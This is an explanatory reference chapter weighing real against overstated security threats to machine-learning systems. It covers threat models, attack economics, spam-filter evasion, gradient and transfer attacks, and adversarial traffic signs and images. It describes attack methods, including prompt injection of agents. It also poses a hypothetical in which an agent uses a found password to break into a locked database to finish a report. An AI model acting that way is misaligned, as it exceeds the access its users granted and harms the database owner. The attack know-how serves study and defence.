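# Overstated and Real Security Threats from Machine Learning Systems

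## Attacks on machine learning, attacks with it, and what counts as evidence

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a spam filter by hand, a programmer writes rules, such as one that blocks any email offering free watches. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects many old emails, each labelled as spam or legitimate, and runs a learning algorithm on them. The algorithm adjusts internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. This process is called training, the emails are the training data, and the finished program is the model. Once in use, or deployed, the model classifies new, unlabelled emails. Fraud detectors, image recognisers and the large language models behind chatbots are made in broadly the same way, though a language model learns to continue text instead of sorting it. An agent is a language model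 connected to tools that let it browse, send email or run code.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool simple filters and still leave the message readable. The field drew wide attention only in 2014, after a team found that image-recognition networks fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024.

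Many of those papers study a model on its own, but almost nobody deploys one that way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes what usually surrounds a model: software that prepares the input, fixed rules, and further code or a person who decides what to do with the output. Some inputs never reach the model. The paper describes Facebook's defence against spam as having four layers. The first checks whether a script is posting, the second whether the account gained its access honestly, and the third whether it behaves like a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of the post, using the kind of model that research papers often attack. A spammer has to get past all four layers and, after a failure, usually cannot tell which one blocked the attempt.

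Attackers can also exploit the parts of a system around the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before an image recogniser sees it, which causes the recogniser to correctly label a different picture from the one submitted. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, add that data from daily operation often flows back into training, so anyone who can send the system inputs may have some influence over later versions of the model.

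### Three kinds of threat

People file at least three different things under "AI security threats".

One kind of threat is an attack on a machine learning system. For example, an attacker pads a spam email with harmless words so that the filter lets it through, or plants false examples in the training data.

Another kind of attack uses AI against somebody else. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write a thousand phishing emails, or clone a voice to fool a bank clerk. The model may be working exactly as its developer intended. Apruzzese and colleagues call this "offensive ML" and exclude it from their study as a separate field.

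An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking anything. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a report, and the agent runs into a locked database, finds a password in an old file and uses it to get in. The database's owner has suffered an intrusion that no person intended. The standard classifications barely cover such cases. NIST limits its own to deliberate attacks.

These categories are not always distinct. In prompt injection, a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and an agent follows it. The agent does the damage, but this is an attack on a system because there is an attacker, who first compromises the agent's own system. A criminal who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules and has it write malicious code has both attacked a system and used it for an attack. Asking who intended the harm and whose system they manipulated usually settles how to classify a case. The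 classification matters because evidence for one kind of threat is of little use in judging the others. A million AI-written phishing emails, for example, are no evidence that anyone is tampering with training data.

### Weakness, harm and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method for using it. An incident is an event in which somebody's system suffers unauthorised access, damage or misuse. Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how much harm it would do.

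Suppose a garden shed has a padlock that opens if you pull hard. That is a vulnerability, and a neighbour who has discovered it by pulling has an exploit. If the shed holds only a $10 rake and the chance of theft is one in fifty a year, the expected loss is 20 cents a year, and a better lock would be a waste of money. If the owner then parks a $3,000 motorbike inside, the expected loss at the same odds rises to $60 a year, although the padlock is no weaker. The odds will also rise once a thief has seen the motorbike. Someone who inspects only the padlock would miss this increase in risk.

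Security specialists classify harm by the property it damages. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. An attacker breaches it by working out a spam filter's parameters or recovering private emails from its training data. (NIST and much of the research literature call this property "privacy".) Integrity means the system's outputs are what they should be. If a spam email is marked as legitimate while everything else runs normally, that is an integrity failure. Availability means the people who rely on the system can keep using it. Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the messages in a spam filter's training set could make the filter unusable.

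### What a threat model contains

"Spam filters can be beaten" means little without details of who can beat them and how. A threat model provides these details by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

A spammer's goal might be to get one particular message into as many inboxes as possible, or into one chosen person's inbox, which is a different problem. Capability covers what the spammer can change, which includes their own emails and perhaps the filter's training data. Changes to the emails are constrained because people must still be able to read the offer. Strategy is the method the spammer chooses with all this in mind, such as adding innocent words.

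Researchers have formalised the attacker's knowledge more than the attacker's goal or capability. Biggio and Roli write it as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the model uses (for a spam filter, mostly words), f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four is making a white-box attack. An attacker who can only send inputs and look at outputs is making a black-box attack, and there is a broad range of partial knowledge between the two. In a keynote eight years later, Biggio (2025) still presented attacks by goal, capability and knowledge.

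Biggio and Roli stress that a black-box attacker still knows something about the target system. The attacker knows what the system is for, and so roughly what its training data looked like. The attacker also needs some idea of which features matter. For example, if a malware detector works by monitoring programs as they run, adding code that never runs will not change its output, however cleverly the code is chosen.

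White-box tests are useful because they give the worst case. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) examined how often outsiders are in a position to mount white-box attacks by surveying 271 people who work on AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through social media and professional networks, and the question was about open access, so the figures leave out dishonest employees and thieves who steal the model. Access also doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. Even so, the eightfold gap is a good reason to check whether a result depends on white-box access before worrying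 about it.

### Five levels of documentation

A threat model states what an attack requires. This reference uses a separate scale to show whether anyone has carried the attack out.

| Level | What the evidence must contain |
|---|---|
| 1. Argued | A reasoned account of how the attack would work, but no successful trial |
| 2. Shown in a laboratory | A successful trial, with its conditions reported, on a model or system that the researchers set up themselves |
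| 3. Shown by researchers on a deployed product | A successful trial on a product that real customers use, by testers who meant no harm |
| 4. Used in the wild | Traces of a real attacker using the method on a real target, such as captured messages or server logs |
| 5. Harm measured | A count of what victims lost, with grounds for thinking that they would not have lost it otherwise |

When an agent does harm without an attacker, level 4 means that it harmed a real system whose owner had not agreed to a test.

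The most similar published scale comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" label with three values: feasible (the attack works in research), demonstrated (it works in an exercise on a realistic system) and realized (a real attacker has used it in an incident). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter attacks by this label. The five-level scale adds a lowest level for attacks that nobody has made work yet and a highest level for attacks whose damage somebody has counted.

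A high level shows that an attack is real, but not that it is common or causes large losses, because one confirmed case is enough for level 4 and one measured loss, however small, is enough for level 5. A low level is only weak evidence that an attack isn't happening, because victims seldom report attacks publicly. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Yet in a single month's logs from one security company, they found 100 phishing pages that had confused its detector, mostly through simple tricks like blurring or cropping a logo.

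### A spam filter at each level

In 2003, evasion of learned spam filters was supported only by argument. The programmer Paul Graham had promoted Bayesian filters, which score each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reasoned that spammers could evade such a filter in only two ways, by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were already trying both. He reported that this wasn't working and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. This does not count as level 4 because real attackers were trying to evade real filters but had not succeeded.

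The first trials settled little. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006), John Graham-Cumming recalls presenting two attacks on a Bayesian filter in 2004. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical. The companies he quotes disagreed about whether the threat existed, and he noticed that those selling other kinds of filter said the attack worked, while the makers of Bayesian filters said it didn't.

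Firm laboratory evidence came in 2005 from Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Both kinds of filter they studied give each word a weight, positive if it is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate email, and block a message if its total weight passes a threshold. In an invented example, if the threshold is 2.0, "prize" weighs 2.0 and "click" weighs 1.5, an email with both words scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" (−0.6), "attached" (−0.5) and "Thursday" (−0.5) lowers the total to 1.9, so the email gets through even though it still contains "prize" and "click".

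Lowd and Meek trained their spam filters on about half a million emails that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words to spam made the filters more likely to block it, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Adding words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. An attacker with a well-chosen list and no feedback from the filter needed about 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who could send test messages needed about 30. Lowd and Meek calculated the figure of 150 from the weights of their own filters, without sending any email. Their early results also suggested that frequent retraining makes the attack less effective.

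In 2019, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security attacked a deployed product from the email security company Proofpoint, which was writing its spam scores into the headers of the messages it handled. The researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the scoring model on them, and used the copy to learn which words earned a good score. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a summary that classes the episode as an exercise, reports that emails written using those words got past the live system. In the terms above, this was a black-box attack that breached first confidentiality and then integrity.

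The weakness received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) concedes that every version of the product was affected but rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10, "Low". According to the company, it updated its spam rules every five minutes, the copied score was only an interim one, and most customers ran a second spam engine alongside. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in a low number, but its reasons are specific and resemble the layers at Facebook.

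Captured emails provide evidence of use in the wild. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that the security team, monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, found spammers hiding text in their messages by making it transparent or shrinking it to nothing. The reader might see only a notice from PayPal, while the filter also processes the hidden words. This is Graham's "more good words" technique without the gibberish that used to give it away. TechRadar's *Hidden text "salting" is letting hackers craft devious email attacks* reports that one English phishing email contained hidden French, which confused Microsoft's language detection, and the filter let it through. In its own test, Cisco Talos also showed that hidden words could make a small language model interpret a phishing email's demand for action as an attempt to schedule a meeting. That result counts as laboratory evidence, even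 though it appears in the same article as the real attacks.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such emails between April and July 2026 in retail-themed phishing alone. Barracuda sells email security, and its count includes only the emails it detected. It is unknown how many others reached readers.

Level 5 would require that missing number. Suppose a company receives 10,000 phishing emails with hidden text and 1,000 get through, but only 100 would have done so without it. The hidden text then accounts for 900 extra deliveries. If one in 300 recipients of those emails falls for the phishing and loses $400, the harm is three victims and $1,200. These figures are invented because Cisco Talos and Barracuda published no real ones. Cisco Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored". Estimates of the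 global cost of spam can't supply the number, since they include all the spam that needed no hidden text. On this evidence, evasion of spam filters by hidden text is at level 4.

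## Why a proven weakness can be a small risk

In July 2022 an employee of the security firm Sophos wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the company's main concern. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong, and researchers had by then published thousands of papers on attacks of this kind. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, explained the company's thinking. Many commoner attacks already got past detection, so why put this one first? Apruzzese and colleagues, who quote the exchange, make the same case at length, and so do several other researchers. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

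1. Most attackers want money, so they launch an attack only if they expect it to pay.
2. A simpler method usually pays better than a sophisticated attack on the model.
3. Real systems have other defences, which an attack on the model alone does not overcome.
4. So most organisations should give sophisticated attacks on models low priority.

Someone can accept all of this and still agree that the models are vulnerable. The dispute is over how likely an attack is and how much protection is justified.

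### Attacks have to pay on average

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) examines why most internet users escape harm from online crime despite poor security. In one survey it cites, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked each year below 5%.

Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks people in bulk spends effort on failures as well as successes, and can't tell in advance which targets are weak. Suppose that 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these rates gives one compromised account per million customers attacked. If that account holds $100 and 100 criminals try the same attack, each can expect $1 for attacking a million customers.

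A simplified version of their formula gives the attacker's profit as

N·p·v − F

where N is the number of targets, p the share of attacks that succeed, v the value of each success and F the cost of building the attack. (The full version also lets costs grow with the number of targets, and reduces the takings by the chance that a bank stops the fraud.)

Suppose a criminal plans to send phishing emails to 100,000 people and makes $20 from each success. The criminal can pay for a custom tool that disguises each email to get past the filter, or use a few crude, well-known tricks.

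| Attack | Success rate (p) | Cost to build (F) | Takings (N·p·v) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | 2% | $50,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Crude | 1% | $500 | $20,000 | $19,500 |

The refined attack works on twice as many people but loses money. It would break even at a cost of $40,000, but the criminal would still make more money from the crude attack unless the refined one cost less than $20,500. A research paper that reported only success rates would rank the refined attack higher.

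This argument assumes an attacker who wants money and doesn't care whose. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who pursue one victim for as long as it takes. For that last group, N is 1. If breaking into a particular company is worth $5 million and the refined attack has a 30% chance of succeeding, the expected takings are $1.5 million, and the $50,000 is small by comparison.

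Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs wealth to be visible and concentrated in few hands. Average profit is therefore a fair guide to what will happen to ordinary users but a poor one for a ministry. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, are sceptical about most adversarial attacks but make exceptions for those on governments, financial institutions and companies whose models end up inside many other firms' products.

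### Simpler methods usually work

Researchers once 3D-printed a turtle that an image recogniser labelled as a gun. In his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier points out that an intruder could instead break into the computer and swap the labels "gun" and "turtle", and nothing in the software would flag the change. He compares machine learning with encryption. Mathematicians have broken many ciphers, but in practice attackers mostly bypass the encryption, because the software, computers and people around it are much less secure.

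Raff and colleagues make the same point about medical scans. An attacker with enough access to secretly alter a scan and make a model miss a cancer could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) critiques one published attack, in which the attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open a patient's record without authorisation. A model monitors the hospital's access log for suspicious requests, so the attacker makes a series of innocent-looking requests as cover. To choose them, the attacker must know the model's inner workings and, even in the less demanding version of the attack, about 24,700 entries in that week's log. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 entries. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but Eykholt and colleagues note that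 such an insider could bypass the detector entirely.

The evidence about real criminals mostly fits this explanation. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a company's logs relied on tricks like blurred logos, although nobody can prove how the attackers made them. Better attacks may have gone unnoticed, since the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, not those that fooled it completely.

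A simple method can still cause a large loss. In one of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues review, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a person) to fool the facial recognition system that a Chinese government tax office used to approve invoices. They took $77 million. This was an attack on a machine learning system, and anyone who dismissed such attacks because the ones in research papers are impractical would have missed it.

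The premise is weakest on how much effort future attacks will take. According to Berlin, computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces varied examples with no telltale pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues analyse a 2021 evasion contest that gives some idea of the labour involved. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors. The winners, two specialists from the security firm Kaspersky, sent the detectors only 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. Another entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers often measure effort by counting queries, and by that measure the winners' attack would look like less work than the other entrant's.

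AI coding tools can reduce the cost of engineering time. Suppose they cut the cost of the refined phishing attack from $50,000 to $5,000. It then becomes more profitable than the crude attack, earning $35,000 against $19,500, although the filter is as strong as before. Reusing the refined attack can also make it the more profitable one. Even at $50,000, its total profit overtakes the crude attack's in the third campaign, at $70,000 against $59,500, provided that it still works by then. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining models regularly because this limits how long an attack stays useful.

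Cheaper attempts also give criminals a wider choice of victims. In Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. To reach that rate, the criminal has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else, which is very hard. If attempts become so cheap that one success in 2,000 covers costs, the trait only has to be five times as common.

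Schneier himself gives two reasons why an attacker might prefer to go through the model. Sending the model strange inputs is safer than breaking into a network and may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its conventional security, the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Other defences surround the model

An attack on a model has to reach the model first. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, which Apruzzese and colleagues call automation, access, activity and application. The automation layer looks for scripts, so it also obstructs the usual black-box attack, which takes thousands of automated queries. The layers also share information. If an account looks fake but the evidence is too weak for the access layer to block it, the activity layer can allow it fewer actions. A further step chooses the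 response, which may be a ban, a deleted post, a puzzle to prove that the user is human, or nothing for now. The same post can draw different responses on different occasions, so a spammer learns little from any one of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three layers lets through 20% of the spam that reaches it, and the content model in the fourth lets through 10%. Of 10,000 spam posts, 8 appear on the site. A perfect attack on the content model raises that to 80, because the first three layers still block the other 9,920. Real layers are less independent than this, so a person who posts by hand from a stolen account may get past several at once.

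Other defences act after the attack has succeeded. If a bank stops 80% of fraudulent payments, the $5,000 version of the refined phishing attack earns $3,000 and the crude one $3,500, so the crude attack pays better again. Florêncio and Herley suggest that fraud detection may be the best investment a bank can make, since it protects careless customers as well as careful ones.

Academic research has mostly left out these surroundings. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% covered only deep learning, the family of methods based on large neural networks, and 63% used images. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Each paper may be sound, but together they reveal little about the risk to, say, a bank that detects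 fraud with a simpler model and three other checks.

Grosse and colleagues found a similar mismatch between research and practice when they surveyed practitioners. Only 6.6% of respondents had publicly accessible training data, but of 16 research papers on data poisoning (tampering with training data), 13 assumed an attacker who could alter 10–30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Most of the black-box evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. It was more common to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

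Some of the survey's results also suggest that the risk is not always small. About a third of respondents had systems open to black-box evasion. Among respondents who gave outsiders no access to their training data, 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it before it was collected.

Relying on limited access also conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in security that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. Secrets leak, and attackers can buy some products and study them. Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, which anyone could buy, and found strings of text that made malicious files look harmless to its model. Raff and colleagues concede that making the model harder to fool was one of the few real remedies. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents adapted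 third-party models, which an attacker may also be able to obtain. Still, Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore lowers p in the profit formula for as long as it lasts.

### When a stronger model is worth its price

Even a likely attack may not justify the defence against it. The standard defence against evasion is a robust model, one trained to resist altered inputs. According to Raff and colleagues, training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as normal training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

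They calculate when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that the ordinary model falls for every attack, that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models break even when

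z = A·q

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it is no more than 0.95 percentage points less accurate, which means at least 94.05% accurate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes do equal harm, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. A bank may get its money back after wrongly lending to an honest customer, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a mistake on an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model can give up 8.7 points of accuracy under the same calculation, instead of 0.95.

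The other weak point is q, the likelihood of an attack. Raff and colleagues had no measurements, so they used their own judgement to rate each type of attack as "low", "medium" or close to zero. They advise companies to check a random sample of the model's predictions by hand, which would at least set an upper limit on q. Until a company does this, its case for giving attacks low priority rests on a guess, though a reasonable one if the company has little to steal and can reverse its mistakes.

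### Which premises hold for language model agents

Most of this work predates agents. The 88 papers are from 2019 to 2021, and Grosse and colleagues' survey, run between April and July 2023, excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Readers can't apply these percentages to agents, but they can check the premises one at a time.

The premise about profit holds for criminals who attack agents, but not for an agent that breaks into a database while trying to finish its user's report, because in that case there is no attacker for the cost to deter.

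Attackers will presumably keep preferring simple methods, but with agents this is no longer reassuring. Fooling an image recogniser usually took some mathematics, so attackers had reason to bypass the model. A prompt injection is an instruction in ordinary language, and writing one may take an afternoon. If F is $50, with the same 100,000 targets and $20 per success as before, a success rate of one in 10,000 still yields a profit of $150. Herley observes that the profit constraint disappears if an attack costs nothing, and a prompt injection costs almost nothing to write.

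The premise about other defences is partly true. Developers can surround an agent with fixed rules, narrow permissions and requests for human approval, and a bank's fraud checks still apply when an agent orders the payment. But many agents read text from strangers as part of their normal work, so an attacker can reach the model without breaking into any system. The agent then acts through its user's accounts, so a check like Facebook's access layer, which tests whether an account got its permissions legitimately, would not flag the activity.

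The value of a successful attack can also change. Fooling a spam filter gets one email into an inbox, where a person still has to fall for it. An agent that follows a planted instruction may be able to send the email or make the payment itself. When v is high and F is low, the profit formula gives no reason to rank attacks on the model last.

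## Adversarial examples

Sophos gave adversarial examples low priority because more common attacks were already succeeding. Whether other organisations should do the same depends partly on how these inputs work and how effective they are against products whose internals the attacker can't see.

### What makes an input adversarial

Take an input x that a model labels correctly. An adversarial example is an input x′ that someone has made from x so that the model's label changes although the correct label stays the same. Most research also limits the size of the change, usually with the bound

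|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

so that no single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, moves by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the bound by the precision of the data. An ordinary digital picture stores nothing finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. In practice researchers often allow larger changes. The bound is a rough substitute for "a person wouldn't notice", and criminals don't have to respect it.

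Two other kinds of failure can look like adversarial examples. In an ordinary error, the model gets an unaltered input wrong. In an out-of-distribution failure, the input is unlike the training data, as when a company adopts a new logo that was not in the data used to train its bank's fraud detector. Both can happen without anyone intending them. To distinguish an adversarial effect from unfamiliarity, an experimenter can test random changes of the same size. If they reduce accuracy as much, the attacker's calculations did not make the changes more effective.

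### Small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a linear model with 1,000 inputs, each weighted 0.1 or −0.1, flags a web page as phishing when the score is above zero. A phishing page scores 0.6, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.01.

The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score. A thousand changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the page gets through. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues write the full shift as ε·m·n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is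 the number of inputs. A picture has many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can have a large total effect.

A deep network has no single list of weights, but an attacker can use its gradient instead. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers L by adjusting the model's parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises L by adjusting the input. The gradient ∇L lists how fast L rises as each input value rises, and the "fast gradient sign" step is

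x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every input moves by the full ε in the harmful direction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this is the largest change the bound permits, and that the attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel. For the linear model, the formula gives exactly the change described above. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. One network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

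They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what it predicts. The step works, but why it works on deep networks is less clear than the arithmetic suggests.

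### Repeating the step, and doing without the gradient

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step may miss the most damaging change. An iterated attack might take ten steps of ε/10, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing any value outside the bound back within it. Iterating doesn't help on the linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) traces the iterated version to work by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016.

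Computing the gradient requires white-box access, but a black-box attacker can estimate it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did this to design a small textured ball that disrupts robots. They added a random pattern to the ball's texture and measured how badly a simulated robot performed, then subtracted the same pattern and measured again. The difference between the two results shows roughly which way to adjust all 128 × 128 pixels. They repeated this 500 times for each pairing of robot model and task, which took about a week on a powerful processor.

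The other black-box method is transfer. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a model they have, called a surrogate, and uses it on the target. This can work because models trained for the same job often make the same mistakes, even if their designs and training data differ. Several surrogates usually work better than one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies altered images meant to get an AI agent to break a price limit, reports success rates against GPT-4o of 13% and 16% with single surrogates and 41% with two. Adding two more raised the rate only to 45%. Transfer needs no test queries to the target, so the target's owner gets no early warning.

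### What phishers did, and what contestants did

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the look of well-known brands. They restricted the search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as too uncertain to decide on automatically. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots until they had 100 candidates that could be adversarial examples, which took 4,600 pages. They discarded the other 4,500 as out-of-distribution, for example because a site had a new logo or kept changing its background. If the remaining pages were similar, the whole set contained about 200 candidates.

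Many pages combined several tricks. Of the 100, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 16 left the name out, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it and 12 used a different logo. Blurring and cropping stop software from reading the text in a logo, and phishers have used such methods for decades. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not prove whether the attackers had guessed or calculated their changes, and the only way to be certain would be to ask them.

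In the 2021 evasion contest, skilled teams could freely test altered phishing pages against seven detectors. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing. A page evaded a detector if that probability was below 0.1 and the page still looked the same in a browser. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Those numbers partly reflect the rules, which broke ties in favour of fewer queries. The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors and attack those, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred, they relied on their expert knowledge of web pages instead. Their 42 days also included time spent waiting to see how their rivals did. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated the job and spent little effort on each query. A criminal who pays for labour but not for queries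 might well prefer the approach that came fourth.

### Do stickers on road signs endanger self-driving cars?

The best-known claim about adversarial examples is that printed patterns can make image recognisers misread or miss a traffic sign. It reached the newspapers in 2017, when researchers demonstrated the effect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader, and presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. Most demonstrations, however, used academic models, and some tests still differ greatly from road conditions. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed their altered signs on A4 paper, and some of the results come from photographs taken half a metre away.

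In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether the attacks work on cars that people can buy. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a recogniser, using two surrogate models to make the stickers. They then drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign.

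Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two, which both used a stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

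Suppose that a sign is in view for five seconds, that the car memorises it after seeing it for one second, and that an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each second. An attack that hides the sign must work in all five seconds, so it succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while an attack that fakes a sign needs to work in only one, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A researcher who averaged over the camera frames would report a 50% success rate for both.

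Memorising signs can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't do it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that did. Wang and colleagues tested only at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine, with three runs per combination, and they had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023 is generous, since it counts every car the brands sold, not just the models tested.

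False signs are a more serious problem, as the memory effect would suggest. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that sign-recognition systems mistake for signs. They drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each set-up, and in 97% of the drives the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that didn't exist. Only 21% of the people they asked thought the images showed a real sign.

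An attacker could put up an ordinary fake sign instead. Ma and colleagues reply that a poster resembling graffiti or an advertisement would arouse less suspicion, but only 41% of their participants thought such images were likely to appear in daily life. They tested two cars and two types of sign, and caused unnecessary emergency stops only in a simulator.

The claim about stickers is therefore overstated if it means that stickers can reliably hide a stop sign from cars in general. There is better evidence that some commercial sign readers treat false signs as real. The danger depends on how the car responds, and in both sets of road tests the measured result was a symbol on a screen.

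### Images shown to chatbots

The language models behind most chatbots now accept pictures, and transfer attacks work on them too. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, changed each pixel value in a picture by at most 16/255 so that a model would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They computed the changes on freely available image models. In August 2026 the attack succeeded in 66.7% of trials on five commercial models. The success rate was lowest on GPT-5.6 Luna (55.7%) and highest on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%), and it was 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. In a smaller test on six earlier models, filters such as image compression reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%.

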